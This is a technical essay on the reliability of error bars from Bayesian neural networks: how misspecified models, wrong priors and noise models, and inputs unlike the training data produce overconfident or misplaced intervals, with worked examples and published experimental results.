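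In the example, the two fifths of cases with the widest intervals have error rates of 8% and 18%, so both go to review. The 400 reviews cost 400, and the 18 errors left among the other cases cost 360, for a total of 760. Accepting everything would cost 1,400, and reviewing everything would cost 1,000.

The 5% limit applies to the error rate within each fifth. The risk–coverage curve averages over all the cases kept, so it is at 4.25% for the four narrowest fifths even though the error rate in the fourth is 8%. A user who applied the limit to the curve would accept the fourth fifth, raising the total cost to 880. Relying on the network's stated chances would also raise the total cost, to 800, because it would send the third fifth to review as well.

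The threshold changes if reviewers make mistakes. When they catch only 80% of errors, a review prevents an average cost of $16p$, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds 6.25%. Some kinds of error may also do more harm than others. One of Kronheim and colleagues' networks predicted whether a set of physical parameters was valid. When they also accepted sets that reached the cut-off only after three standard deviations were added to the prediction, the share of valid sets found rose from 95.5% to 98.2%. More invalid sets got through, but a slower program could catch those later, whereas it would never check a valid set that the network had rejected.

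The estimated error rates are uncertain. Eight errors in 200 cases is a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 7.7%, so accepting the third fifth may be a mistake. With 2,000 cases in the group, the user would know a rate of 4% to within about 0.9 percentage points. Dividing the cases into more width groups would match each new case more closely to its group, but would leave fewer held-out cases in each.

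If a new case has a wider interval than any in the held-out data, it should go to review, because no error rate has been measured for similar cases. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases with narrow intervals. Otherwise they would have no way to notice that those predictions had become less accurate.

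## How a wrong model produces narrow intervals around wrong answers

Held-out data can show that narrow intervals miss too often, but not why. One common cause is misspecification, which means that no setting of the weights, combined with the assumed noise, matches the process that produced the data. As data accumulate, the sampled networks' predictions still converge, but to a wrong answer.

### Why the posterior settles on the closest wrong model

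Bayes' theorem only compares settings of the weights with each other. For two settings $w_1$ and $w_2$ and $n$ independent observations,

$$\log\frac{p(w_1\mid D)}{p(w_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,w_1)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,w_2)}$$

The prior enters once, while every observation adds a term to the sum. With many observations, the average of those terms approaches $K(w_2)-K(w_1)$, where

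$$K(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x,w)}\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the true distribution of outcomes, and the expectation is over real data. $K(w)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_0$ to the distribution given by the network with weights $w$, and it is zero only if the two match.

Suppose $K(w_1)$ is smaller than $K(w_2)$ by 0.01. After 1,000 observations, the log odds in favour of $w_1$ have grown by 10 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 22,000. After 10,000, they have grown by 100. The growth depends only on the difference, so a badly wrong setting still ends up with nearly all the probability if every alternative is worse.

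Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, turned this argument into a theorem. Apart from a technical limit on likelihood ratios, it has four conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Some distribution $P^*$ in the model has the smallest divergence from the truth, and that divergence is finite.
- The prior gives a probability of at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$ to distributions almost as close to the truth as $P^*$, where $L$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_n$ is a distance that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.
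- The model is not too complex, in the sense that at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ sets of a suitable kind cover the distributions at any given distance from $P^*$ beyond $\varepsilon_n$.

The total posterior probability of all distributions further from $P^*$ than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ then tends to zero. This requires the model to stay fixed as the data grow. In Fisher and Marzouk's experiments the networks grew, and exact intervals could stay wide.

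The conditions on the prior and on complexity matter more when the model is wrong. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the posterior does not concentrate near the model's closest distribution to the truth, even though the prior puts some probability there.

Approximate inference does not avoid this problem. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei proved that, under certain conditions, variational posteriors centre on the same parameter value as the exact posterior, the one that brings the model closest to the true data distribution.

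### A straight line through a curve

If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, then $K(w)$ equals the expected squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The closest network therefore has the smallest expected squared error, and we can calculate it in a simple case.

Let $y=x^2$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the model be a straight line. By symmetry, the best-fitting line is flat, and its height is the average of $x^2$, which is 0.333. At $x=0$ the line is 0.333 too high, and at $x=1$ it is 0.667 too low.

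Suppose the modeller knows the noise level and fixes it at 0.1. The posterior standard deviation of the line at $x=0$ is then about $0.1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 with 100 points and 0.001 with 10,000. The extra data makes the error bar ten times shorter but doesn't move the prediction, so the distance between the prediction and the truth grows from 33 standard deviations to 333.

At least a test on held-out data would expose this model at once, because its 95% intervals for new observations contain only about 38% of them. The fault is harder to see if the model learns the noise level from the data. The best constant noise variance equals the average squared error of the line, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* for linear models in general. Here it is the variance of $x^2$ plus the true noise variance:

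$$\frac{4}{45}+0.01=0.0989$$

The learned noise level is the square root, 0.31, about three times the true level. The next table compares the two versions, with coverage calculated for large samples.

| | Noise fixed at 0.1 | Noise learned |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at x = 0 with 100 points | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Spread at x = 0 with 10,000 points | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Error of the line at x = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
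| Coverage of 95% intervals for new observations, overall | 38% | 96% |
| Coverage at x = 0 | 8% | 99.8% |
| Coverage at x = 1 | almost 0% | 31% |

With learned noise, the interval for a new observation runs from −0.28 to 0.95 at every input. It is much too wide in the middle of the range and in the wrong place at the ends, since outcomes at $x=1$ vary around 1. Overall coverage looks fine because the interval contains too many outcomes in the middle and too few at the ends. More than 90% of the misses occur in the 10% of cases where $x$ is beyond ±0.9, where coverage is about 66%. In large samples, sorting the cases by interval width reveals little because the widths are almost identical, but sorting them by $x$ shows the problem clearly.

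Learning the noise level triples the width of the interval for the underlying function, but with 10,000 points the true value at $x=0$ is still about 106 standard deviations from the interval's center.

### The width around the best approximation can be wrong too

One might defend the narrow interval as a statement about the best straight line, leaving aside whether that line is right. Even this weaker claim can fail. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, studied models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. They assume that the model is smooth, that a single parameter value is closest to the truth, that the posterior narrows around it at the usual rate, and that the prior is continuous and positive there. The posterior then approaches a Gaussian with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ is the curvature of $K$ at the closest value.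 The best-fitting value, however, varies from one dataset to another with covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}V^{-1}JV^{-1}$$

where $J$ is the covariance of the slope of the log likelihood for a single observation. In a correct model $J=V$ and the two expressions agree. In a wrong model they usually differ, so the posterior has the right centre but the wrong width.

For the height of the line with noise fixed at 0.1, $V$ is 100 and $J$ is 989. With 100 points, the posterior standard deviation is 0.010, but the height varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.031, so the 95% interval contains the best line's height only 47% of the time. Learning the noise level corrects the interval's width by raising the posterior standard deviation to 0.031, but it doesn't change how far the best line is from the truth.

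A wrong model can also make intervals too wide. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model estimates a mean and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, a 95% interval contains the mean 99.99% of the time, and if it is 3, only 49% of the time. The theorem does not carry over directly to the weights of a neural network, because reversing signs produces several settings that approximate the truth equally well. But it shows that we can't generally assume a Bayesian interval has the right width for the best approximation.

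### Bias that the model counts as noise

The learned noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.31 because the model had no other way to account for the curve. In *Position* (2025, revised 2026), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that this happens throughout deep learning. In their view, methods that split uncertainty into noise and spread count bias as noise and leave it out of the spread.

The argument starts from Kendall and Gal's way of learning the noise, which matches the predicted variance to the expected squared error at each input. For a predicted mean $\hat f(x)$, that is

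$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2(x)$$

Here $f$ is the true function and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the true noise variance. If we keep the flat line and let the noise vary with $x$, the learned noise is 0.35 at $x=0$ and 0.67 at $x=1$, though the true noise is 0.1 at both. (In practice the line would also move, because points with high learned noise count for less.) The interval for a new observation is now too wide at both inputs. A user who looks at the two terms separately would see high noise and low spread, and wrongly conclude that neither more data nor a better model could help, when adding an $x^2$ term would reduce the learned noise to 0.1.

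Jiménez and colleagues tested this with artificial data from the curve

$$y=\sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise}$$

The noise has standard deviation $x^2$. Between $x=0$ and $x=0.4$ there is almost no noise, but the curve oscillates more than seven times. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise is large. A good method should therefore give high spread below 0.4 and high noise above it. Below 0.4, the networks in a deep ensemble all fitted nearly the same curve, which missed the oscillations. The spread there was therefore low, and the learned noise was well above the true noise.

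To measure what the spread leaves out, they drew 20 datasets from the same process and trained ten networks with different random starts on each. The variation among all 200 networks includes the effect of which dataset was drawn. A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so it cannot directly measure that effect. The next table gives averages over the test inputs, with the spread converted from a variance to a standard deviation.

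| Method | Spread, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Spread, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new datasets | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| HMC | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

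For deep ensembles and dropout, the average bias exceeds the spread at both sizes. These averages probably understate the problem for inputs below 0.4, since about 82% of the inputs come from the easier region above 0.4.

The last two rows do not fit the claim that spread is too low. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to a failure to learn the process, and HMC's noise estimates support this explanation. With 100 points, HMC overestimated the noise standard deviation by almost 8 on average, although the true value never exceeds 1. Results from a sampler that fits this badly are weak evidence of how the exact posterior would behave.

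Their general conclusion that existing estimates of spread are fundamentally incomplete is also too strong for exact Bayesian inference with a correct prior. In the earlier one-parameter problem, the posterior mean $y/2$ shrinks the observation halfway towards zero, so its bias is $-\theta_0/2$ for a true value $\theta_0$. The squared bias averages 0.25 over the prior, and the variance of $y/2$ over repeated observations is also 0.25. Their sum, 0.5, equals the posterior variance.

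The spread therefore includes the amount of bias expected under the prior. It misses any bias beyond that, such as the bias from a true value of 3 in the one-parameter problem, a curve that no line can fit, or oscillations that the prior or the training method makes improbable.

### Whether a flexible network avoids the problem

Unlike a straight line, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. If the true function is continuous, the closest such network should be practically identical to it on that range.

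Jiménez and colleagues accept the mathematics but distinguish two kinds of bias. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best network of the chosen kind, and it may well be negligible for a flexible network. Estimation bias is the gap between that best network and the average result of training. It arises because a finite dataset does not determine the function and because training needs some form of regularisation, such as a prior, a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

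Their experiment separates the two fairly well. The retrained networks had four hidden layers of 100 units, roughly 30,000 weights for a curve with one input, so size was hardly the obstacle. But only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a dataset of 100 points has about 18 there to cover more than seven oscillations. No method could reliably recover the curve from so few. Many different curves were consistent with the data, and the ensemble's mistake was that its networks agreed on one.

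The reply is right that this kind of bias can shrink with more data. When the training set grew from 100 to 500 points, the average bias of the retrained networks fell from 0.08 to 0.04, while a straight line's bias would have stayed the same. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, because every network made 500 passes through its data, so the networks with more data were updated about twice as many times.

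The spread also shrank, so the deep ensemble's ratio of bias to spread fell only from about 1.8 to 1.6. An interval misleads when the bias is large compared with its width, so reducing the bias helps little if the width shrinks almost as fast. As data is added, the ratio grows without limit for a straight line, but a flexible network may keep it roughly constant or, with enough data, reduce it.

Making the mean function more flexible also doesn't correct errors in other parts of the model. A network of any width still has the wrong likelihood if it assumes constant noise when the noise varies, or if it treats related errors as independent. It also can't correct faulty measurements. If every thermometer used in training reads one degree too high, all the sampled networks will learn the same error, and their predictions will agree.

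### Wrong noise models

Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2006 that a Bayesian regression that assumes Gaussian noise can still learn the true function when the real errors are not Gaussian, provided the prior suits the function. Even then, the interval for a new observation can be wrong, because its shape comes from the assumed noise.

Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can make an interval much too narrow. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 readings, ten in each of ten buildings. Each reading has a variance of 1, half of which comes from an offset shared by all the readings in the same building. A model that treats the errors as independent gives the average a standard deviation of 0.10. The correct value is $\sqrt{0.5/10+0.5/100}$, or 0.23, so the model's 95% interval contains the true average only about 60% of the time. With 10,000 readings from the same ten buildings,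 the model's standard deviation falls to 0.01, but the correct value is still 0.22, and coverage drops to 7%.

Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior can move away from the right function even when the model contains it. In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides how to generate each point. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ is noise around zero. On tails, $x$ and $y$ are exactly zero. The true function is therefore $y=0$ everywhere. The model averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its only wrong assumption is that the noise is the same at every input.

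After 100 points the posterior mean was a wiggly curve, and as the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards polynomials of higher and higher degree. This happened even though the true function is a constant, the simplest polynomial, the prior gives it substantial probability, and the points at zero lie exactly on it. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, so that the noise was constant as the model assumed, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

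They call the mechanism hypercompression. Their main experiments, which used linear functions of many independent inputs, show it most clearly. When all the inputs are zero, every linear function without a constant term predicts zero, whatever its coefficients. A mixture of many wrong functions therefore makes confident predictions at these easy points and scattered ones elsewhere. This imitates noise that varies with the input, which no single member of the model can do. The functions in the mixture are bad and their average predicts poorly, but the mixture still gets a better log likelihood than the best single member, so a user who judged the model by log likelihood alone would not notice the problem.

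In those experiments, the outcome depended on only four inputs, and the model could use up to 50 or up to 100. In a longer early version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) also divided the actual squared error by the squared error the posterior predicted, so a ratio above 1 means overconfidence. With constant noise, Bayesian inference did very well on this ratio and on prediction error, and having 100 candidate inputs instead of 50 made no difference. With half the points at zero, it did badly on both measures. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 candidates than with 50.

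How much this matters in practice is debatable. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case an evil choice and say they have not proved inconsistency, which would mean that the posterior never recovers when the number of candidates is unlimited. When they moved the easy points elsewhere and gave them a little noise, the effect was smaller but persisted. They also cite real datasets on which their remedy, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior, clearly beat ordinary Bayesian inference. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved inconsistency for an artificial classification problem in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*.

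*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models in density estimation, inconsistency (the posterior failing to converge to the true distribution) requires a prior that encodes implausibly precise information about the true distribution. This does not contradict Grünwald and van Ommen, whose model excludes the true distribution and whose prior can favour the best distribution in the model.

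### The same failure in neural networks

*On the Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Neural Networks* extends the question from linear models to neural networks. Its results differ between HMC and variational inference, so it is hard to give one answer for all Bayesian neural networks. HMC shows the exact posterior more faithfully if its chains have explored it properly, whereas a variational result reflects both the wrong noise model and the approximation.

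Good predictions from variational inference would be weak evidence of robustness in a test like this. Mean-field variational inference can ignore the data in very wide networks. It did so in Sheinkman and Wade's networks, and *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves this for activation functions such as tanh. If the true function is zero, as in the coin-toss experiment, a method that ignores the data and returns a prior centred on zero still gives perfect predictions.

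Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, found strong evidence that variational inference, the Laplace approximation and small-batch Langevin sampling do not update on data as exact Bayesian inference would. When the data arrived in stages, these methods lost information from earlier data. Theorems about exact posteriors, favourable or not, may therefore not hold for these methods.

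### Wrong priors

Enough data can outweigh a prior that gives the true function a low probability, so such a prior does less lasting damage than a wrong likelihood. However, a network with more weights than observations may never have enough data. A prior that excludes the true function has the same effect as a model that cannot represent it.

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested both assumptions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and a network predicts its future reward. (This is a different van der Vaart from the author of the theorems.) They trained ordinary networks on 18 tasks and pooled the weights from one layer. Extreme weights were more common than a Gaussian would allow, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. Using it as the prior improved the program's performance, and a prior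 learned from other tasks improved it further.

Bayesian methods in this field usually assume Gaussian errors. That assumption also failed in statistical tests on 19 tasks, where neither a Gaussian nor the similar logistic distribution described the errors properly. In one game, the noise level that gave the best performance did not match the observed errors, so a noise setting tuned for performance is not a measurement of the noise.

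These experiments measured rewards, not the coverage of intervals, and the weights depend on training as well as on the task. Izmailov and colleagues had earlier found that, in classification, the choice of prior over the weights had only a limited effect and Gaussian priors did well. So the evidence that Gaussian priors on weights make error bars unreliable is weaker than the evidence that wrong noise models do.

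A user who knows that a model is wrong may still not know whether to narrow or widen the posterior. Van der Vaart and colleagues improved performance by lowering the temperature, which narrows the posterior, and they used no data augmentation that could explain the benefit. In the coin-toss experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen's method set the weight of each observation to about 0.4 instead of 1, which generally widens the posterior.

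### Signs of bias that a user can look for

Repeated measurements under identical conditions give an estimate of the noise that does not depend on the network. In the straight-line example, their standard deviation would be 0.1, whereas the model has learned 0.31. The variances differ by 0.089, so the typical bias is the square root of that, 0.30. When the outcomes come from a computer program that always returns the same answer for the same input, any learned noise is error in the model. Some researchers who fit simplified formulas for the forces between atoms now allow for this explicitly.

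Another check is to train the model on a quarter of the data and then on all of it. If the model has a fixed number of parameters, the spread should roughly halve. If the error on held-out data barely changes and is larger than the measured noise, the remaining error is probably bias. A larger network can help confirm this. If the learned noise drops sharply on both training and held-out data, the smaller network had fitted part of the pattern as noise.

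Plotting the signed errors against the input shows where the model is biased. The straight line's errors average zero over all inputs, but outcomes fall below the line in the middle and above it at both ends. If the predictions were correct, the errors would show no such pattern when plotted against any input.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, treating the spread as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and using several methods together. Treating the spread as a lower bound is a sensible default for deep ensembles, but their HMC and Laplace results show that the spread can be far too large. Using several methods helps only if the models differ, since HMC, variational inference and the Laplace approximation would all put the straight line at about 0.333 at $x=0$.

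## Why error bars can fail on inputs unlike the training data

A network can be accurate where it has training data and still fail on inputs that look different. Its error bars may not widen on those inputs, because away from the data the prior largely determines how much the sampled networks' predictions differ, and the training data offer little check on the prior there. Users often expect wider error bars because no data constrain the predictions to be similar. Neal's early plot for the robot arm showed this widening, but Bayes' theorem does not require it.

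### The prior over functions sets the spread

Each setting of the weights gives one function, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. In a Gaussian process the modeller writes this prior down directly, as a kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one observation at $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

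$$k(x_*,x_*)-\frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the observation reduces it. The next table gives the resulting standard deviation for two kernels, both with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The smooth kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. The periodic kernel, $e^{-2\sin^2(\pi d)}$, allows only functions that repeat every unit of distance.

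| Distance from the observation | Spread, smooth prior | Spread, periodic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the smooth prior, the spread returns to its full prior value within a few units of the observation, but with the periodic prior it is as small 100 units away as at the observation. The narrow interval is justified if the function repeats, and wrong if the pattern stops somewhere beyond the data.

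D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, fitted models with both kinds of prior to data from a periodic function. The periodic prior predicted better, with a mean squared test error of 0.014 against 0.029 for the other, but its spread did not show where the data ended. They see a trade-off, since prior knowledge that improves predictions can also remove the disagreement that would flag an unfamiliar input. An extreme case is a model with only two candidate functions that differ everywhere. Once the data have ruled one out, the spread is zero at every input, including unfamiliar ones.

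Neural networks also have a prior over functions, although it is implicit. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied this prior in infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. Their training inputs formed clusters in a plane. With a smooth kernel, the spread of predictions was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. With ReLU networks, the spread did not follow the clusters in this way. Finite networks sampled with HMC gave similar results, so the infinite width is probably not the cause.

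One reason error bars can fail on unfamiliar inputs is that a ReLU network's prior variance depends on the input's distance from the origin. For an infinitely wide network with one input, one hidden layer and variances of 1 for the weights and biases, the prior variance is $1+(1+x^2)/2$. Before training, the standard deviation is 1.2 at $x=0$ and 7.2 at $x=10$. An unfamiliar input near the origin therefore has a much smaller prior standard deviation than one further out.

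This is consistent with an experiment by Foong and colleagues, where exact inference widened the interval in a gap between clusters. The spread of a ReLU network can grow away from the data, but a user cannot count on it. D'Angelo and Henning also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits. They then compared the clothing image with the smallest spread to the test image of those digits with the largest. The clothing image had a much smaller spread, so the two groups overlap, but this comparison does not show by how much.

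A modeller can choose a network whose prior behaves more like the smooth kernel, for example by using cosine units instead of ReLU units. D'Angelo and Henning show that this works in two dimensions, but warn that the link between spread and the density of the data probably weakens badly for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. The prior on the weights also matters. With the same network and data, two Gaussian priors of different widths both led to good fits at the training points but gave very different intervals elsewhere.

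### How confident a ReLU classifier becomes far from the data

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays on one linear piece, and the output grows linearly with distance. A two-class network turns this output into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, so a single network's confidence approaches 100%, even if the input is meaningless. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved this in 2019.

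Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights puts a cap on the confidence. If the output at some input has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across the sampled networks, the averaged probability of the favoured class is approximately

$$\text{logistic}\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

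Far from the training data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. For example, if the mean output is 2 at a training input and grows in proportion to the input, multiplying that input by 10 or 100 gives a mean of 20 or 200.

| Input multiplied by | Single network | Standard deviation half the mean | Standard deviation twice the mean |
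|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 96% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 96% | 69% |

The Gaussian prevents near-certainty, but it does not guarantee low confidence. In the third column, the averaged network is more confident far from the data than at the training input, even though the spread of its outputs is a hundred times larger. Widening the Gaussian lowers the cap on confidence towards 50%. With the Laplace approximation, users can do this by raising the prior variance, but that also lowers confidence at ordinary inputs.

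Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to cap the network's confidence, which supports the common last-layer methods that need little compute. In their two-dimensional example, the cap was low and confidence fell with distance from the data, as a user would hope. The proofs cover two-class problems and the limit very far from the training data, whereas most unfamiliar inputs in practice, such as a blurred photograph, are only moderately far from it.

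### A pixel that is always black

A shift in the inputs can make the model average less accurate as well as the interval less reliable. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues were more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, which people could still recognise, the HMC networks were right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network. Across 16 kinds of corruption, HMC was the least robust of the five methods in the study.

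Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, for example, many pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every image. Let $w$ be the weight from such a pixel to one unit in the first hidden layer, and let $W'$ stand for all the other weights. If $w$ and $W'$ are independent under the prior, the lemma states that

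$$p(w, W' \mid D) = p(w)\,p(W' \mid D)$$

The weight $w$ affects the network only through its product with the pixel's value, which is zero in every training image, so the likelihood does not depend on $w$. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, and it splits into a factor for $w$ and a factor for everything else. The posterior for $w$ is therefore the same as its prior.

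A conventionally trained network ends up with $w$ close to zero, because the penalty on large weights shrinks it and the training data don't counteract the penalty. In each network sampled from the posterior, $w$ has a random value. This affects the output only when an image has some brightness at that pixel. If the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1 in a test image, the random weights add a disturbance with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$ to the signal entering every hidden unit. In the conventional network, the added signal is close to zero.

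The same happens with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in training. Suppose two sensors always agree in the training data. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. If one sensor later reads too high and the other equally too low, each sampled network multiplies the error by its own random weight difference.

Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST by projecting the sampled weights onto directions in which the training images hardly vary. The distribution of the weights in those directions almost exactly matched the prior. Noise added to test images along the 50 directions of least variation harmed the model average but not the conventional network, while noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. In convolutional networks, the relevant directions are those in which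 small image patches, rather than whole images, hardly vary. Shifting an image sideways barely changes its patches, and the HMC networks performed well on shifted images.

A cruder approximation than HMC can be more accurate on inputs unlike the training data. On noisy MNIST images, a fully connected network was right 43.2% of the time with HMC, 62.5% with mean-field variational inference and 70.6% with conventional training. A mean-field distribution treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent most of the combinations of weights that the training data leave undetermined. It can represent a single undetermined weight, so a pixel that is black in every training image should harm mean-field inference as much as HMC. The gap between these two methods therefore probably comes from combinations of pixels.

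Very small datasets leave more combinations undetermined. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on MNIST, while conventional training reached 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

### A prior that removes the random weights

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to make the prior narrow in the directions where the inputs do not vary. They call it the EmpCov prior, and it applies to the weights of the first layer:

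$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In directions where the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights are almost zero, much as in a conventional network. The prior uses the training inputs but not the outcomes.

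This prior improved accuracy on most of the shifted test sets for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, making these Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. But the Bayesian networks still did worse than a single conventional network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and convolutional networks on MNIST improved little.

The new prior did not protect against misleading patterns in the training data. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct class in every training image but not in the test images. A fully connected network was 87.0% accurate with the new prior and 90.8% accurate with the usual Gaussian prior. The ten pixels varied a lot in the training images, so the new prior allowed large weights on them.

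The remedy also has a drawback that accuracy does not measure. Networks with near-zero weights on an unused input all ignore it, so their predictions do not spread out when it changes. This is appropriate for specks of noise in the corner of an image. But if the unused input is a warning light that never came on during training, the networks will give the same confident prediction whether it is on or off. A modeller has to decide in advance which new variation is harmless, because the data contain no evidence about it.

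Lowering the posterior temperature works in a similar way. At a temperature of 0.01, the standard deviation of a weight that the data don't determine falls to a tenth of its value under the prior. In the tests on MNIST, cooling helped against some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy on brightened and striped images, with no significant improvement on average.

### Whether the spread warns of the error

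Random weights differ between the sampled networks, so they should increase the spread of the predictions. In a linear model, this would be their only effect, because their contributions would average to zero. The model average would stay the same and the interval would widen, as a user would want.

ReLU units behave differently because they cut off negative signals. If a hidden unit's signal is normally zero, adding a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 raises the unit's average output from zero to 0.40 and gives the output a standard deviation of 0.58.

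Suppose that 100 such units feed the network's output, each through a weight of 0.1 that the data have fixed. The averages add up, so the model average moves by $100\times0.1\times0.40=4.0$. The random parts partly cancel, so the spread grows to only $0.1\times\sqrt{100}\times0.58=0.58$. The model average is then wrong by almost seven times the spread. If half of the 100 output weights were −0.1 instead, the model average would not move and the spread would still be 0.58. The interval widens in both cases, but it is wide enough only when half the weights are negative.

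Results on corrupted images also suggest that the spread only partly reflects a network's errors. A classifier that is right 44% of the time does limited harm if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence is also about 44%. In Izmailov and colleagues' convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian probabilities were on average better calibrated than those of a single conventional network, but under heavy corruption they were much worse calibrated than a deep ensemble's. For two kinds of corruption at the highest intensity, one of them pixelation, they were also worse than the single network's. Calibration scores measure the whole prediction, not just the spread, but they would have been better if the spread had fully reflected the errors.

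Izmailov and colleagues argue that a network with good uncertainty estimates should not be very unsure about a picture that is still plainly recognisable. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs therefore matters even if the network is only meant to flag them. A user who sends predictions with wide intervals to a reviewer would send many cases that an ordinary network gets right, and would still miss cases where the model average had shifted by more than the interval widened.

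### How well uncertainty identifies unfamiliar images

The HMC study also tested whether the networks could detect unfamiliar images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish its test images from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method rates a random image from the other collection as more unfamiliar than a random CIFAR-10 test image. Guessing gives 0.5.

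| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN adjusts a single network's confidence to make unfamiliar images stand out. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each training class. On CIFAR-100, the Bayesian networks sampled with HMC performed close to both methods. They were furthest behind on house numbers, which should have been easiest to detect because they look quite unlike the training images. HMC ranked about 12% of those pairs wrongly, compared with about 1% for the Mahalanobis method.

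Izmailov and colleagues used the model average's confidence in its chosen class, so the table does not test the spread directly. Confidence also falls on familiar but ambiguous images, so Henning and colleagues recommend using only the disagreement between models. But disagreement can also mislead, since in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments with some large networks, it was lower on house numbers than on ordinary test images.

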